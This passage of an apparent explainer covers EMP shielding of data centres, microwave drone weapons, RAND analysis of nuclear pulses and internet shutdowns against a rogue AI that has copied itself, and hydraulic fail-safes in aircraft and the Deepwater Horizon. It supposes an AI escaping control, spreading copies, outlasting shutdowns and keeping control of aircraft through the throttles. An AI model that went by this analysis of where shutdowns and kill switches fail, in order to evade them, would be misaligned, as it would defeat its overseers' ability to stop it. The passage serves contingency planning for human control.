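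Cables inside a building pick up more voltage than a short wire does. CISA estimates that, in the worst case, the pulse puts about 20,000 volts on the cables of an unshielded building. A less well-placed explosion might produce 4,000 volts, which metal siding would reduce to 400. Standard tests require ordinary commercial equipment to withstand 500 volts at its data inputs. Many servers in a metal-clad hall could therefore keep working if the pulse could enter only through the walls.

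### Doors, vents and cables

One bad opening can remove most of a shield's protection. Suppose a room's walls provide 80 decibels of shielding, but a worn door gasket lets in a hundredth of the outside field. Equipment near the door is then exposed to 500 volts per metre instead of 5, the same as in a room with 40 decibels of shielding.

Most of the work in building a shield therefore goes into its openings. WBDG, an American guide to building design, calls for unbroken welds along every seam, because even pinholes let in the higher frequencies. A door has to open, so builders line its frame with springy metal fingers that touch the door all the way round. The strictest designs have two doors with a metal vestibule between them, preferably with an interlock so that only one can open at a time.

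Air can enter through narrow metal tubes. A radio wave whose wavelength is too long for the tube fades out within a short distance. For a tube *d* metres across, the lowest frequency that can travel through it, in hertz, is about

f = 150,000,000/*d*,

so a tube 10 centimetres wide blocks everything below 1.5 gigahertz. That is enough for a nuclear pulse, which contains little above a few hundred megahertz, if the tube is more than five times as long as it is wide. Some microwave weapons work at up to 10 gigahertz, and keeping those frequencies out takes tubes about 1 centimetre wide. Narrow tubes also resist the flow of air, which is a drawback in a building full of hot AI chips.

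Cables are a bigger problem than air. A long overhead power line can pick up about 300,000 volts, 15 times the worst case for indoor cables, and carry the surge through the wall. Surge protectors and filters at the entry point can stop most of it if they act fast enough. E1, the first part of the nuclear pulse, rises about a hundred times faster than a typical lightning surge, so a lightning protector may let through three times its rated voltage. Some protectors also wear out unnoticed. The gas-filled type used on radio antennas wears a little with each surge, and if it stops conducting, the radio still works as usual but has no protection.

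Optical fibre can carry data through the shield without picking up a surge, provided that the cable has no metal armour and passes through the wall in a suitable metal tube. The electronics that turn light back into electrical signals still need protection, and fibre cannot supply the power a server needs. CISA describes supplying power with a motor outside the shield that turns a generator inside it through a non-conducting shaft, so no electrical conductor has to cross the wall.

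A shield that passed its tests when new may leak a few years later, after someone has drilled a hole for another cable. DHS's *Electromagnetic Pulse Shielding Mitigations* (2022) recommends inspections before use, every year, and whenever the equipment changes. Owners of AI data centres often replace and rewire equipment, so they would have to inspect their shields frequently.

The cost of shielding need not deter a wealthy owner. CISA expects military-grade protection to add 1% to 5% to the cost of a new system if designers include it from the start. It expects the 30-decibel level to cost far less than 1% at many sites. If the same percentages applied to a $10 billion data centre, military-grade protection would cost $100 million to $500 million. DHS lists national cloud providers' data centres among the facilities that could use a fully shielded room or building.

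### What stays outside the shield

Antennas, outdoor sensors and the heat exchangers that cool the servers cannot work behind a shield, so they are exposed to the full pulse. DHS advises owners to keep spare parts for them. Without spares for the heat exchangers, an AI's servers could survive the pulse but overheat soon afterwards.

A shield also cannot keep the grid running. E3, the slow part of the pulse, can damage transformers many kilometres away, leaving the shielded site dependent on its own generators. The generators need protection too. CISA warns that the automatic switch from grid to generator power can carry a surge from the power line into the generator's electronics.

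CISA recommends 30 days of fuel for its two highest levels of protection. A 100-megawatt data centre that burns 25,000 litres of diesel an hour would need 18 million litres, 15 times as much as for two days. If the owner kept only 1% of the load running, 180,000 litres would be enough. A much-reduced AI could then keep running through a month-long blackout, but only if its cooling also worked at 1% load.

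The AI might still have nothing to control, because routers and telephone exchanges outside the shield may have failed, and so may the controllers in distant plants. DHS suggests satellite links as a backup. Without a backup link, a shielded AI would be as cut off as if someone had disconnected its data link.

### Microwave weapons against drones

A high-power microwave weapon aims a beam of radio energy at a target. The target's wires and circuits pick up the energy, which can disrupt or damage them much as a nuclear pulse does, but only within the beam. The best-documented recent trials are of Leonidas, a weapon made by the American company Epirus.

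On 26 August 2025, Epirus demonstrated Leonidas at Camp Atterbury in Indiana to officials from the United States and nine allied countries. The weapon disabled all 61 drones that flew against it, according to Epirus (2025). Eleven came in groups of two or three, and one flew alone. In one of these flights, a spectator chose which of two neighbouring drones to bring down, and the other flew on unaffected. At the end, a single pulse disabled the other 49, which flew as a swarm.

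Axios was the only news organisation at the event, and its report *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025) confirms that the 49 quadcopters went down together. It is an eyewitness account, so it cannot establish how strong the field was or how well the drones could resist it. Epirus also arranged the flights to suit its spectators and the site's limits. The weapon was the company's 2022 model. Epirus published no range for it, but said it expected the July 2025 version to reach more than twice as far.

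Unmanned Airspace's *Epirus’ Leonidas defeats 49-drone swarm with one electromagnetic burst* reports that the US Army selected Leonidas after field tests for a programme to protect its forces, and in July 2025 signed a contract for about $43.6 million that included two second-generation systems. The purchase shows some confidence in the technology and is better evidence than a demonstration for visitors, though it doesn't reveal how the weapon performed in the tests.

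Britain's Ministry of Defence announced in April 2025 that soldiers had brought down two swarms of drones with a similar weapon, which uses radio waves. It gave the weapon's range as up to one kilometre.

The beam spreads out as it travels, which limits its range. Far from the antenna, the field weakens in proportion to distance, so the field at 1,000 metres is a tenth as strong as at 100. Shielding shortens the range by the same factor as it weakens the field. If a weapon can stop an unprotected drone at one kilometre, 20 decibels of shielding, a tenfold cut in the field, would reduce that range to about 100 metres. However, a metal enclosure adds weight, and the motors, cameras and antennas need openings or cables through it.

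In December 2025 a smaller Leonidas, mounted on a pickup truck, disabled a drone that received its commands through an optical fibre, according to Epirus (2026). Jamming doesn't work on such a drone because it has no radio link. The fibre picks up no microwaves, so the beam presumably acted on the drone's electronics. A microwave beam could also stop a drone flown by an on-board AI, where there is no link to cut.

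Epirus calls this the first known case of its kind and released a video, but has not disclosed the truck-mounted weapon's technical characteristics. Militarnyi's *Neutralizes Fiber-Optic Drones* reports that analysts think the weapon is meant for close-range protection. An Epirus spokesman told Sanchez (2026, *SAS 2026*) that the company has also tried a maritime version in an exercise sponsored by the US Navy. Almost all the published results still come from Epirus, and independent measurements of range against different drones would be much more informative than another perfect test result.

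Microwaves are less suited to stopping an AI in a data centre because the building and metal racks weaken the beam, and the weapon has to be nearby. If officials can get that close with the owner's consent, they can usually open a breaker instead, which does less damage.

### How many nuclear explosions it would take

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers how the United States could respond if an AI outside human control had copied itself around the world, or soon would, and posed an imminent threat to the US government and to people in general. Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, looks for responses with global reach that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice. That excludes cutting the power to individual data centres, and microwave weapons, which he thinks would be difficult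 to use on a global scale.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that E1 damages the electronics the AI runs on. A single explosion less than 100 kilometres up can expose more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area receives less than half the peak field. Vermeer estimates that the field exceeds 75% of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of about 180 kilometres.

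The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometres. Dividing by 100,000 gives 80 explosions, in the middle of Vermeer's range of roughly 50 to 100. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

0.1 × 150,000,000/100,000 = 150 explosions.

Vermeer offers the tenth as an extreme example. The number would fall if a weaker field did enough damage, or if the AI ran only in a few known places. It would rise if copies of the AI might be anywhere. He thinks a global effect would probably take hundreds of explosions.

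A higher explosion exposes a larger area, but the field on the ground is weaker. A bigger bomb would barely raise the peak field.

### Four conditions for a nuclear pulse to work

Vermeer argues that such an attack would be worth considering only if the pulses did enough damage, enough suitable weapons were available, the attack harmed the AI more than it harmed people, and no nuclear-armed country retaliated.

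Nobody can be sure how much damage a pulse would do to a data centre. Three quarters of the standard peak is 37,500 volts per metre, which falls to 3,750 inside a windowless metal-clad hall. A field of that strength disturbed a traffic-light controller in the EMP Commission's tests, but cars stalled only at about 30,000 or more. Neither result is much help in predicting the effect on a modern server, which has protection against static electricity and a metal rack around it. Vermeer suspects that the ordinary construction of large computing facilities may shield them especially well. He thinks a pulse is more likely to damage the grid, and a long blackout could eventually stop the AI as well. But data centres have generators, and two days of fuel would give an AI time to act or its owner time to find more fuel.

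The number of weapons is less of an obstacle for the United States, which has several thousand nuclear warheads. Vermeer is concerned about whether enough of them have a suitable design and a missile that can deliver them to the right height. The explosions would also have to be spread out in time, because each one ionises the air, which weakens the next pulse until the air recovers. He writes that the necessary interval is unknown. If the explosions had to happen one at a time, ten minutes apart, 150 of them would take about 25 hours. Explosions on opposite sides of the world could probably happen at the same time, but even an hour's delay would matter, because a large model can be sent over a fast connection in under three minutes. Copies could move from places the attack hadn't reached yet to places it had already hit, wherever some equipment there still worked.

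The hardest condition to judge is that a pulse must harm the AI more than it harms people. People need electricity for water, hospitals and food distribution, and they would need telephones and computers to fight whatever was left of the AI. Some of their equipment would survive. In 2022, DHS counted 77 installations where radio stations could keep broadcasting from shielded shelters with their own generators. But an AI that had prepared shielded robots or backups might recover faster than a society without a grid.

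If the AI needs people to maintain it, a collapse of the grid would probably stop it within weeks, since nobody would be delivering diesel or replacing broken parts. In Vermeer's scenario, the AI may be able to survive without human maintainers, so a grid collapse might not stop it. And if the AI did depend on people, they could refuse to supply it and would not need to destroy their own infrastructure first.

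Finally, other nuclear powers would see missiles launched without warning and explosions above their territory. Vermeer writes that without prior communication and a convincing signal of intent, the attack would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Even allies might respond in kind. Governments could reduce the danger by agreeing on the attack beforehand, but if they trusted each other enough to permit nuclear explosions overhead, they could also agree to cut the power to their own data centres, which would make the pulse much less necessary.

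Vermeer concludes that a nuclear pulse may not be viable and is extremely unlikely to meet all four conditions if it has to work worldwide. His analysis is preliminary, and he took the area of the strong field from a published diagram. Even if that area were twice as large, his example would still require 75 explosions, and the objections about shielding and retaliation would remain.

### Why an internet shutdown is unreliable too

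An internet shutdown would do less physical harm and would be meant to keep copies of the AI from spreading or coordinating. Vermeer examines three ways to shut the internet down.

The internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks, each of which announces to its neighbours the addresses it can reach. If the largest carriers all withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. To do this, the United States would need to control nearly all of those carriers simultaneously, and most of them are probably outside the country. Monitoring systems would also detect the change and might reverse it automatically. A capable AI might set up new routes through smaller networks.

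Another target is the domain name system, the directory that translates a website's name into a numerical address. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of it, and nine of these organisations are based in the United States. That makes the directory easier to shut down than the carriers' routes. But many computers keep copies of recent entries, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI that had stored the numerical addresses wouldn't need the directory.

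Disconnecting the cables is the most direct method. More than 1,000 exchange points connect networks to each other, and over 600 undersea cables are in service or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The rest could still travel over satellites, smaller exchanges and the private links of large technology companies.

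Slowing the traffic is much less useful than stopping it. A model that takes 160 seconds to send over a fast connection would still take less than two days over one a thousand times slower. Commands to copies already running are tiny, so even a very slow link can carry them.

Even a complete internet shutdown would leave every existing copy of the AI running, and people would have to find and remove the copies without using the internet. It would also interrupt payments, emergency services and the control of some industrial plants. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor, told USA Today in September 2026 that only shutting down the whole internet could guarantee that a kill switch worked on an AI agent, because the program that directs the agent can run anywhere and switch between models. Vermeer's analysis suggests that a full shutdown would not guarantee it either.

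Vermeer rates a third kind of response, software that attacks the AI, as relatively more promising but highly speculative. One version would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needs. Another would find and delete copies of the AI. Both would have to break into the same machines as the AI, and a program able to defeat it might be hard to control. Restrictions that kept the copy-deleting program under control could also make it too weak, though it would have whole data centres to run on, while the AI might have to steal its computing power.

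### Preparing smaller cuts in advance

Early action is more important because there is no good global option. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. They want developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

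RAND also ran an exercise four times in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. Participants also wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A nuclear pulse would be a particularly dangerous choice before officials knew who was responsible, and it could destroy the records they needed to find out.

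Vermeer therefore favours planning with other countries before a crisis, so that many local and national authorities can act quickly at the same time. He told USA Today that stopping an AI in a single building or data centre could be "trivially easy", for instance by cutting its power or blocking its internet access. But disconnecting a data centre took more than an hour during the fire in Strasbourg, so it is probably easy only if someone has prepared for it.

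Someone also has to be willing to shut down the data centre, which interrupts every customer's work, and the company may be held responsible for the losses. Vermeer argued that if the people responsible for a kill switch are not liable for the damage that results from not using it, it may never be rational for them to use it.

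## Hydraulics after the electronics fail: aircraft controls

A hydraulic machine can keep pushing after its electronics stop, because its force comes from oil under pressure. An electromagnetic pulse that burns out a controller usually leaves the steel pumps and cylinders intact. The machine's behavior then depends on the valves between the pumps and cylinders, and on whether a person or a mechanism can still work those valves.

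Aircraft provide the best-documented examples. Pilots of a Boeing 737 can move its control surfaces through steel cables and hydraulic valves. On an Airbus A380 in 2010, debris cut hundreds of wires, and nobody could switch off one of the engines for three hours after landing. On a DC-10 in 1989, debris caused the hydraulic oil to drain out, and working electronics were of little help to the pilots.

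### From the pump to the cylinder

A pump draws oil from a reservoir and pressurizes it. A valve sends the oil to one side of a piston inside a cylinder. As the piston moves, it pushes the oil on its other side through a return line to the reservoir. To reverse the motion, the valve switches which side receives the pressurized oil and which side drains.

The force equals the pressure times the area of the piston. A cylinder with a bore (inner diameter) of 50 millimetres has a piston area of 0.00196 square metres. At 200 bar, or 20 million pascals, it pushes with

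20,000,000 × 0.00196 ≈ 39,000 newtons,

about the weight of four tonnes. The electromagnet that shifts the valve may need only a few tens of watts.

A pump driven by an electric motor stops when the electrical power fails, but one driven by a diesel or jet engine keeps delivering oil as long as the engine turns.

### What each valve does without current

Most directional valves contain a spool, a grooved rod that slides to open some passages and close others. Electromagnets push the spool, and the valve's design determines where it goes when the current stops.

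| Valve | Spool without current | Cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| Spring-centred | Springs return it to the middle, where it typically blocks every passage | Stops and holds |
| Spring-return | A spring pushes it to one end | Travels to the end of its stroke that the designers chose |
| Latched | A catch keeps it where the last command put it | Keeps moving if it was moving |
| Servovalve | It returns close to the middle | Drifts slowly |

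A spring-centred valve suits a press or a crane that should stop where it is. In some versions, however, the valve's middle position connects both sides of the cylinder to the return line, so the load can push the piston freely. Even a valve that blocks every passage leaks a little around the spool, so designers who need to hold a raised load for hours add a separate valve that seals tightly.

A latched valve needs only a brief burst of current to change position, and it stays in position if the supply flickers. It resembles the "hold last value" setting on the water pump, but it holds a direction of travel. If the current fails while the cylinder is extending, the cylinder keeps extending until it reaches the end of its stroke, hits something or runs out of pressure.

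A servovalve meters the flow in proportion to a small current, so a controller can position a load precisely. At zero current the spool should be exactly in the middle, but wear, temperature and manufacturing tolerances leave it slightly to one side. Suppose the valve passes 40 litres a minute at full current and 2% of that at zero current. That 0.8 litres a minute moves the 50-millimetre cylinder about 0.4 metres a minute. During normal operation nobody notices the error, because the controller reads a position sensor and keeps correcting it. Once the controller fails, a cylinder with 30 centimetres left to travel reaches the end in about 44 seconds. Designers sometimes offset the spool deliberately so that the cylinder drifts in the safer direction.

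### How far a cylinder travels after the pump stops

An accumulator is a pressure vessel with gas, usually nitrogen, on one side of a flexible bladder or a piston and oil on the other. The pump forces oil in and compresses the gas. When the pump stops, the gas expands and pushes the oil back out.

If the gas stays at the same temperature, its pressure multiplied by its volume is constant. Five litres of gas at 200 bar that expand until the pressure has fallen to 120 bar fill

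5 × 200/120 ≈ 8.3 litres,

so they push out 3.3 litres of oil. In the 50-millimetre cylinder, that oil moves the piston by

0.00333/0.00196 ≈ 1.7 metres.

The force falls from about 39,000 to 24,000 newtons during the movement. In a fast movement, the gas cools as it expands and has no time to warm up, so it pushes out only about 2.2 litres of oil and the travel falls to 1.1 metres.

The valve determines how long this reserve lasts. A latched valve passing 40 litres a minute would use the 3.3 litres in five seconds, while the servovalve that leaks 0.8 litres a minute would take four minutes. The pressure can last for days behind a tightly closed valve. Engineers use stored pressure in automatic stops that must work without a pump, such as the one on the Deepwater Horizon's oil well.

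After a power cut, stored pressure can keep a clamp gripping or drive a cylinder to the end of its stroke if a latched valve stays open, but pressure alone does not make a machine controllable. Control means comparing where a part is with where it should be and correcting the difference. Without electronics, that usually takes a person who watches the part and works the valve by hand, or a mechanical linkage that makes the correction.

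### A controller made of levers

A feedback linkage connects the valve to both the operator's handle and the part the cylinder moves. Moving the handle opens the valve. As the part follows, its motion closes the valve, so oil stops flowing once the part reaches the position the handle sets.

If *x* is the position the handle asks for and *y* is the actual position, the linkage opens the valve by an amount proportional to *x* − *y*. The wider the valve opens, the faster the part moves, so

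speed = *k*(*x* − *y*).

With *k* equal to 10 per second, the gap shrinks to 37% of its original size after a tenth of a second and to 5% after three tenths. If a gust pushes the part out of place, the valve opens again and the oil pushes it back. The linkage runs the same loop as a programmable controller, but it has no memory that an electromagnetic pulse could corrupt. It cannot choose *x*, so a person or another machine has to set it.

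### Cables and valves on the Boeing 737

An aileron, one of the hinged panels on the wings that roll an aircraft, may be 40 feet (12 metres) from the pilot's control wheel, and at high speed the air pushes back on it hard. AOPA's *Systems Synopsis*, an explanation by the American aircraft owners' and pilots' association, describes how airliners use hydraulic power control units to make the surface much easier to move. On such an aircraft, cables and pulleys open and close the servovalves in these units, so the valves need no electric current.

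In the 737-800, according to Boeing's *737 Flight Crew Operations Manual* (2007), mechanical links connect the pilots' wheel, column and pedals to the power control units of the ailerons, the elevators (which pitch the nose up and down) and the rudder (which turns it left and right). Two hydraulic systems supply the units, and either can move all of these surfaces. Each system has a pump that an engine drives directly. If the electrical supply failed, the links could therefore still work the units' valves, and the engines could still provide the hydraulic pressure.

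If both hydraulic systems fail, the pilots can move the ailerons and elevators with their own strength through the same controls. Boeing warns that this takes more force because of friction and the airflow. The rudder has a standby hydraulic system instead. If one pilot's control column jams, the pilots can separate the two columns by applying enough force, and whichever column still moves can control the elevators. Boeing's *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* describes the same mechanical links and manual operation in the newer model.

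The 737 also lets its pilots disconnect automation from a single actuator. An electric motor tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, on commands from the autopilot or from switches on the control wheels. The crew can cut off these commands themselves in a moment with two cutout switches, much as Google's operators could take the cooling plant out of the AI's control. A pilot can then tilt the stabiliser by turning a separate wheel in the cockpit that pulls on cables, and can stop an unwanted movement by grasping that wheel. The pilot has to supply the force, and Boeing notes that the wheel may be harder to turn in certain flight conditions.

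An aircraft with mechanical controls still depends on electronics for other functions. The 737-800's engines have digital controllers, and if a pulse stopped both engines, their hydraulic pumps would turn only as fast as the airflow through the engines could drive them. Pilots also need working displays when flying in cloud, because without them they may not be able to tell whether the aircraft is level, even if the control cables still work.

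Hydraulic valves can also malfunction when no software is involved. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 737 Series Airplanes* (1994) ordered repeated tests of the 737's main rudder unit after an investigation found a fault in a sliding part of the servovalve. The tests checked for leakage, stalling and reversal, in which the rudder moves the opposite way from the pilot's command. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 737-100, -200, -300, -400, and -500 Series Airplanes* (1997) required owners to fit newly designed units. A board of engineers found, in a report published by the FAA, that jams and other failures could move the rudder without a command, and that some could affect both the main and the standby unit.

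### Fly-by-wire aircraft and their backups

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers. The computers work out how far each control surface should move and send commands to valves at the actuators. The computers can also limit a manoeuvre that would stall the aircraft, which mechanical cables cannot do.

The Airbus A380 is a fly-by-wire aircraft with two central hydraulic systems, green and yellow, and two electrical systems that can also power its actuators. According to ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013), a report by Australia's transport accident investigator, it can fly with only one of the four. Some of its actuators contain their own electric pump and oil. Others use oil from a central system and switch to their own electric pump if that supply fails. In an emergency, a small turbine that drops into the airflow can generate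 electricity.

| What fails | Boeing 737-800 | Airbus A380 |
|---|---|---|
| One central hydraulic system | The other moves all primary surfaces | The other system and the electrically powered actuators move the surfaces |
| All central hydraulic pressure | Pilots move ailerons and elevators by hand | Electrically powered actuators keep working |
| All control electronics | Cables still work the hydraulic valves | The actuators receive no commands |

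The A380's backups therefore handle a loss of hydraulic fluid better than the 737's, but a loss of electronics worse. Duplicate computers help when one breaks down, but a strong pulse would reach all of them at once. An airliner's lightning protection would weaken a pulse by an amount that depends on the aircraft and the condition of its shielding.

Some fly-by-wire designs keep a few cables. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has a mechanical connection to the rudder and the tilting stabiliser. Pilots can use these to keep the aircraft roughly level while they try to restore the computers. Landing that way would be much harder because the cables do not reach the ailerons or elevators.

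### Computing with jets of fluid

A feedback linkage can compare two positions, but more complicated rules need many levers. Fluidic controls calculate with jets of air or oil instead of levers. Engineers at a US Army laboratory developed the idea around 1960, and researchers studied it for missiles, aircraft and other equipment that might have to survive heat, radiation or the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion.

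The basic switch is a channel that splits in two. A jet entering the channel draws in the fluid beside it, which lowers the pressure near the closer wall. The jet clings to that wall and leaves through the outlet on that side. A puff from a small side port pushes the jet to the opposite wall, where it stays after the puff ends, so the switch stores one bit with no moving parts. Other shapes combine signals, for instance by sending the jet to a particular outlet only when both side ports are blowing. In a wider channel the jet doesn't attach to a wall, and a weak side jet bends it in proportion to the side jet's strength, which amplifies an analog signal.

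Fluidic devices have no wires or transistors for an electromagnetic pulse to act on. The US Army flew helicopters with fluidic dampers that sensed unwanted turning and corrected it through hydraulic actuators. This control was purposeful, though narrow, and required neither electronics nor the pilot's attention.

The main drawback of fluidics is speed. A fluidic switch takes roughly a millisecond to change state, so a calculation of 1,000 steps in a row takes about a second. An ordinary chip does it in around a millionth of a second. The signals also travel no faster than sound, so they take at least about 30 milliseconds to cross ten metres of air-filled tube. The jets use power continuously, and dirt can block their narrow nozzles. As chips became cheap, engineers used them for most of the jobs they had considered for fluidics.

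A fluidic controller could still hold a pressure steady after an AI's computers had failed, but it could not run the AI itself. Its resistance to an electromagnetic pulse would be of little use if an electric valve supplied its control signals or an electric compressor supplied its air.

### Qantas flight 32

Qantas flight 32, an A380 with 469 people on board, left Singapore for Sydney on 4 November 2010. About four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc in the inner left engine burst. Fragments went through the wing and the underside of the fuselage and damaged about 650 wires.

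The ATSB found no loss of fluid from either central hydraulic system. But the damage had cut off the readings of the green system's fluid level, pressure and reservoir, and the crew remembered seeing the level fall. Following instructions on the cockpit displays, they tried to disconnect the green system's pumps. The aircraft lost the use of that system and of several ailerons and spoilers, the panels that reduce a wing's lift. The yellow system and the electrically powered actuators kept the elevators, rudders and remaining ailerons working. The crew lowered the landing gear by gravity, and the aircraft landed safely back in Singapore at 03:46 UTC.

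The crew then switched off the engines, but the outer left one kept running. They turned its master switch off again, pressed the fire button, which should have closed the fuel valve, and tried the extinguishers, all without effect. Crew and engineers also tried circuit breakers and tried to move fuel away from the engine. Firefighters sprayed water into the intake and finally foam, which stopped the engine at 06:53:00, three hours and six minutes after touchdown.

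The ATSB traced the problem to severed wires. The engine's low-pressure fuel valve had two motors, and the designers had run their wires along separate routes, one through the front of the wing and one through the fuselage. A large fragment cut the wires in the wing and a smaller one cut those in the fuselage. This kind of motor-driven valve stays in position when it loses power, so it remained open, as a latched hydraulic valve would. The crew had also lost control of a second fuel valve, on the high-pressure side.

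Fuel was still reaching the engine, so its own digital controller could keep it running. Such controllers normally draw their power from a small generator that the engine turns, so they do not need the aircraft's electrical supply. By then that supply was degraded, and all but one of the cockpit displays had gone blank.

The running engine was dangerous because fuel was leaking from the same wing and the brakes on that side had reached more than 900 degrees Celsius. The fire crews covered the fuel with foam, and the passengers stayed on board until stairs and buses arrived on the other side. They began to leave about 50 minutes after landing, the last left about an hour later, and nobody was hurt.

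The ATSB lists earlier cases in which crews could not stop an engine. In 2007 an Airbus A340 hit a wall during a ground test and its cockpit broke off. One engine ran for nine hours, until its tank was empty. In 1982 a DC-10 slid off a runway into water and lost its nose, and its tail engine stayed in full reverse thrust for about half an hour. The DC-10's engines had mechanical fuel controls, so an engine cut off from the cockpit can keep running even without a self-powered computer, as long as it has fuel and air and nobody can close its fuel valve.

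If the fuel valve closed whenever it lost current, one broken wire could stop an engine in flight. A valve that holds its position when it loses current protects the aircraft in the air but makes the engine harder to stop on the ground. Designers of industrial stop circuits face the same choice between safety and availability.

### United flight 232

United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10 with 296 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet at 15:16 on 19 July 1989 when the fan disc in its tail engine broke apart. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) attributes the failure to an undetected fatigue crack. Pieces of the engine broke open the hydraulic systems, and the gauges for all three soon showed no pressure and no oil.

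The DC-10 had several ways to keep its hydraulic pumps running. Each system had two pumps on its engine, other pumps could pass power between systems without mixing their oil, and a generator driven by the airflow could run an electric pump if the engines failed. The crew deployed this generator, but the pump could not produce pressure without oil. An accumulator would not have helped for long either, because its oil would have escaped through the same breaks. The aircraft had no means of moving the control surfaces by hand.

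The designers had separated the pipes to prevent this. One system's pipes ran along the front of the tail surfaces and the other two systems' pipes ran along the rear, and each control surface could use two systems. In the Los Angeles Times article *Fear of Flying*, John Gallipault of the private Aviation Safety Institute said engineers expected all three systems to fail about once in 300 years. Such an estimate depends heavily on the systems failing independently, but here all three had pipes close enough to the same engine for its failure to damage them.

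The radios, many of the instruments and the two engines under the wings still worked. As the aircraft turned right and descended, the captain reduced the thrust of the left engine. The stronger push on the right swung the nose left. This made the right wing move faster through the air and produce more lift, which rolled the aircraft back towards level. An off-duty United instructor travelling as a passenger then took over the two throttles, one in each hand, and also used them to raise and lower the nose.

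This control was purposeful, but slow and coarse. A jet engine takes seconds to change its thrust, and the aircraft takes longer to respond. The instructor had to adjust the power constantly because the aircraft kept pulling to the right, and its nose and wings kept rising and falling. After 44 minutes the crew reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa. They could not use the flaps that normally let an airliner land slowly. In the last 20 seconds the aircraft averaged 215 knots (about 400 kilometres an hour) and was descending at more than 8 metres a second.

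The right wing dropped just before touchdown and hit the ground first, and the aircraft broke up and burned. The accident killed 111 people, and another passenger died of his injuries a month later, but the other 184 people on board survived.

The manufacturer later designed a valve for the DC-10 that closes when the oil in one hydraulic system runs low, which keeps some oil for the control surfaces ahead of a break in the tail. NASA instead wrote software that steers an aircraft with its engines. In 1995 its pilots used the software to land an MD-11, a successor to the DC-10, without moving the control surfaces. A control AI with access to the throttles might do the same, so disabling the hydraulics would not necessarily end its control of an aircraft.

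## An automatic hydraulic stop that failed: the Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer

A blowout preventer is a stack of hydraulic rams on the seabed that must close an oil well, if necessary without help from the rig above. Aircraft hydraulics, by contrast, have to keep moving after a failure.

The blowout preventer beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had batteries and its own supply of pressurised fluid, so it could close the well automatically if it lost contact with the rig. On 20 April 2010 an explosion cut that contact. The automatic stop probably activated within minutes, but it failed to seal the well, which flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. Eleven people died and 17 others suffered serious injuries, according to WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says*.

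### Rams, pods and stored pressure

The rig's owner, Transocean, was drilling the Macondo well for the oil company BP. A steel drill pipe ran down from the rig inside a wider pipe, the riser, then through the blowout preventer and into the well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), a report by the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes four kinds of closing device in the stack:

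| Device | Number | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annular preventer | 2 | Squeezes a rubber ring around the pipe or across an empty hole | Closes slowly, so fast flow can erode the rubber |
| Pipe ram | 3, one of them only for tests | Seals the space around the pipe | Leaves the inside of the pipe open |
| Blind shear ram | 1 | Cuts the pipe and seals the well | Cannot cut the thick joints between lengths of pipe |
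| Casing shear ram | 1 | Cuts thicker pipe | Does not seal |

To close one of these devices, a crew member pressed a button on the rig. An armoured cable carried the signal to two electronic control pods on the stack, called blue and yellow, either of which could operate the device alone. In the pod, current through a coil lifted a small plunger against a spring, which let hydraulic fluid through to move the ram. The fluid normally came from the rig, but accumulators on the stack held enough under pressure to close the blind shear ram in an emergency.

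### The deadman function

A deadman control stops a machine when its operator lets go. The one on this stack, made by Cameron, worked on the same principle. Once someone on the rig had armed it, computers in the pods monitored for three losses:

1. electrical power and communication from the rig
2. communication between the two pods
3. hydraulic pressure from the rig

Only the loss of all three would trigger the stop, so a single broken cable could not make the ram cut the drill pipe. An explosion that destroyed the cables and the hydraulic line together would trigger it without anyone pressing a button.

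Like a watchdog timer, the deadman acted when signals stopped, but unlike a de-energise-to-trip circuit, it needed current to do so. A computer had to detect the loss and then send current from a battery to open a valve. Hydraulic pressure closed the ram, but the trigger was electronic, so a flat battery could disable it.

The designers tried to make up for this with duplicate parts. Each pod had two computers, each with its own 9-volt battery. The two computers shared a 27-volt battery that powered the valves, and each valve had two coils, one for each computer. Any of the four computers should have been able to complete the sequence alone.

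### The evening of 20 April 2010

The crew was preparing to leave the well so that another installation could produce from it later. Workers had cemented the bottom, and people from both companies had misread a pressure test as showing that the cement was holding. At 8 p.m. the crew began replacing the heavy drilling mud in the well with seawater, which was too light to hold back the oil and gas.

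| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8:51 p.m. | Oil and gas begin to enter the well, according to the board's computer simulation |
| 9:31 p.m. | The driller looks into an unusual pressure difference |
| About 9:43 p.m. | The crew closes an annular preventer, which leaks |
| About 9:47 p.m. | The crew closes at least one pipe ram, which seals the well |
| About 9:49 p.m. | The first explosions occur, and data from the rig stop reaching the shore |
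| 9:52 to 9:56 p.m. | A crew member presses the emergency disconnect button on the bridge |

The well was therefore closed when the rig exploded. The gas that fed the explosion had already passed the blowout preventer and was still rising through the riser.

The emergency disconnect should have closed the blind shear ram and then released the riser so the rig could move away. Nothing indicated that it did either. The command needed a working cable, and the rig also had to supply the power and the fluid. The event that makes a remote stop necessary may also destroy the link it needs. *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014), an engineering study for the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, agrees with BP and others that the explosions and fire had already cut communication.

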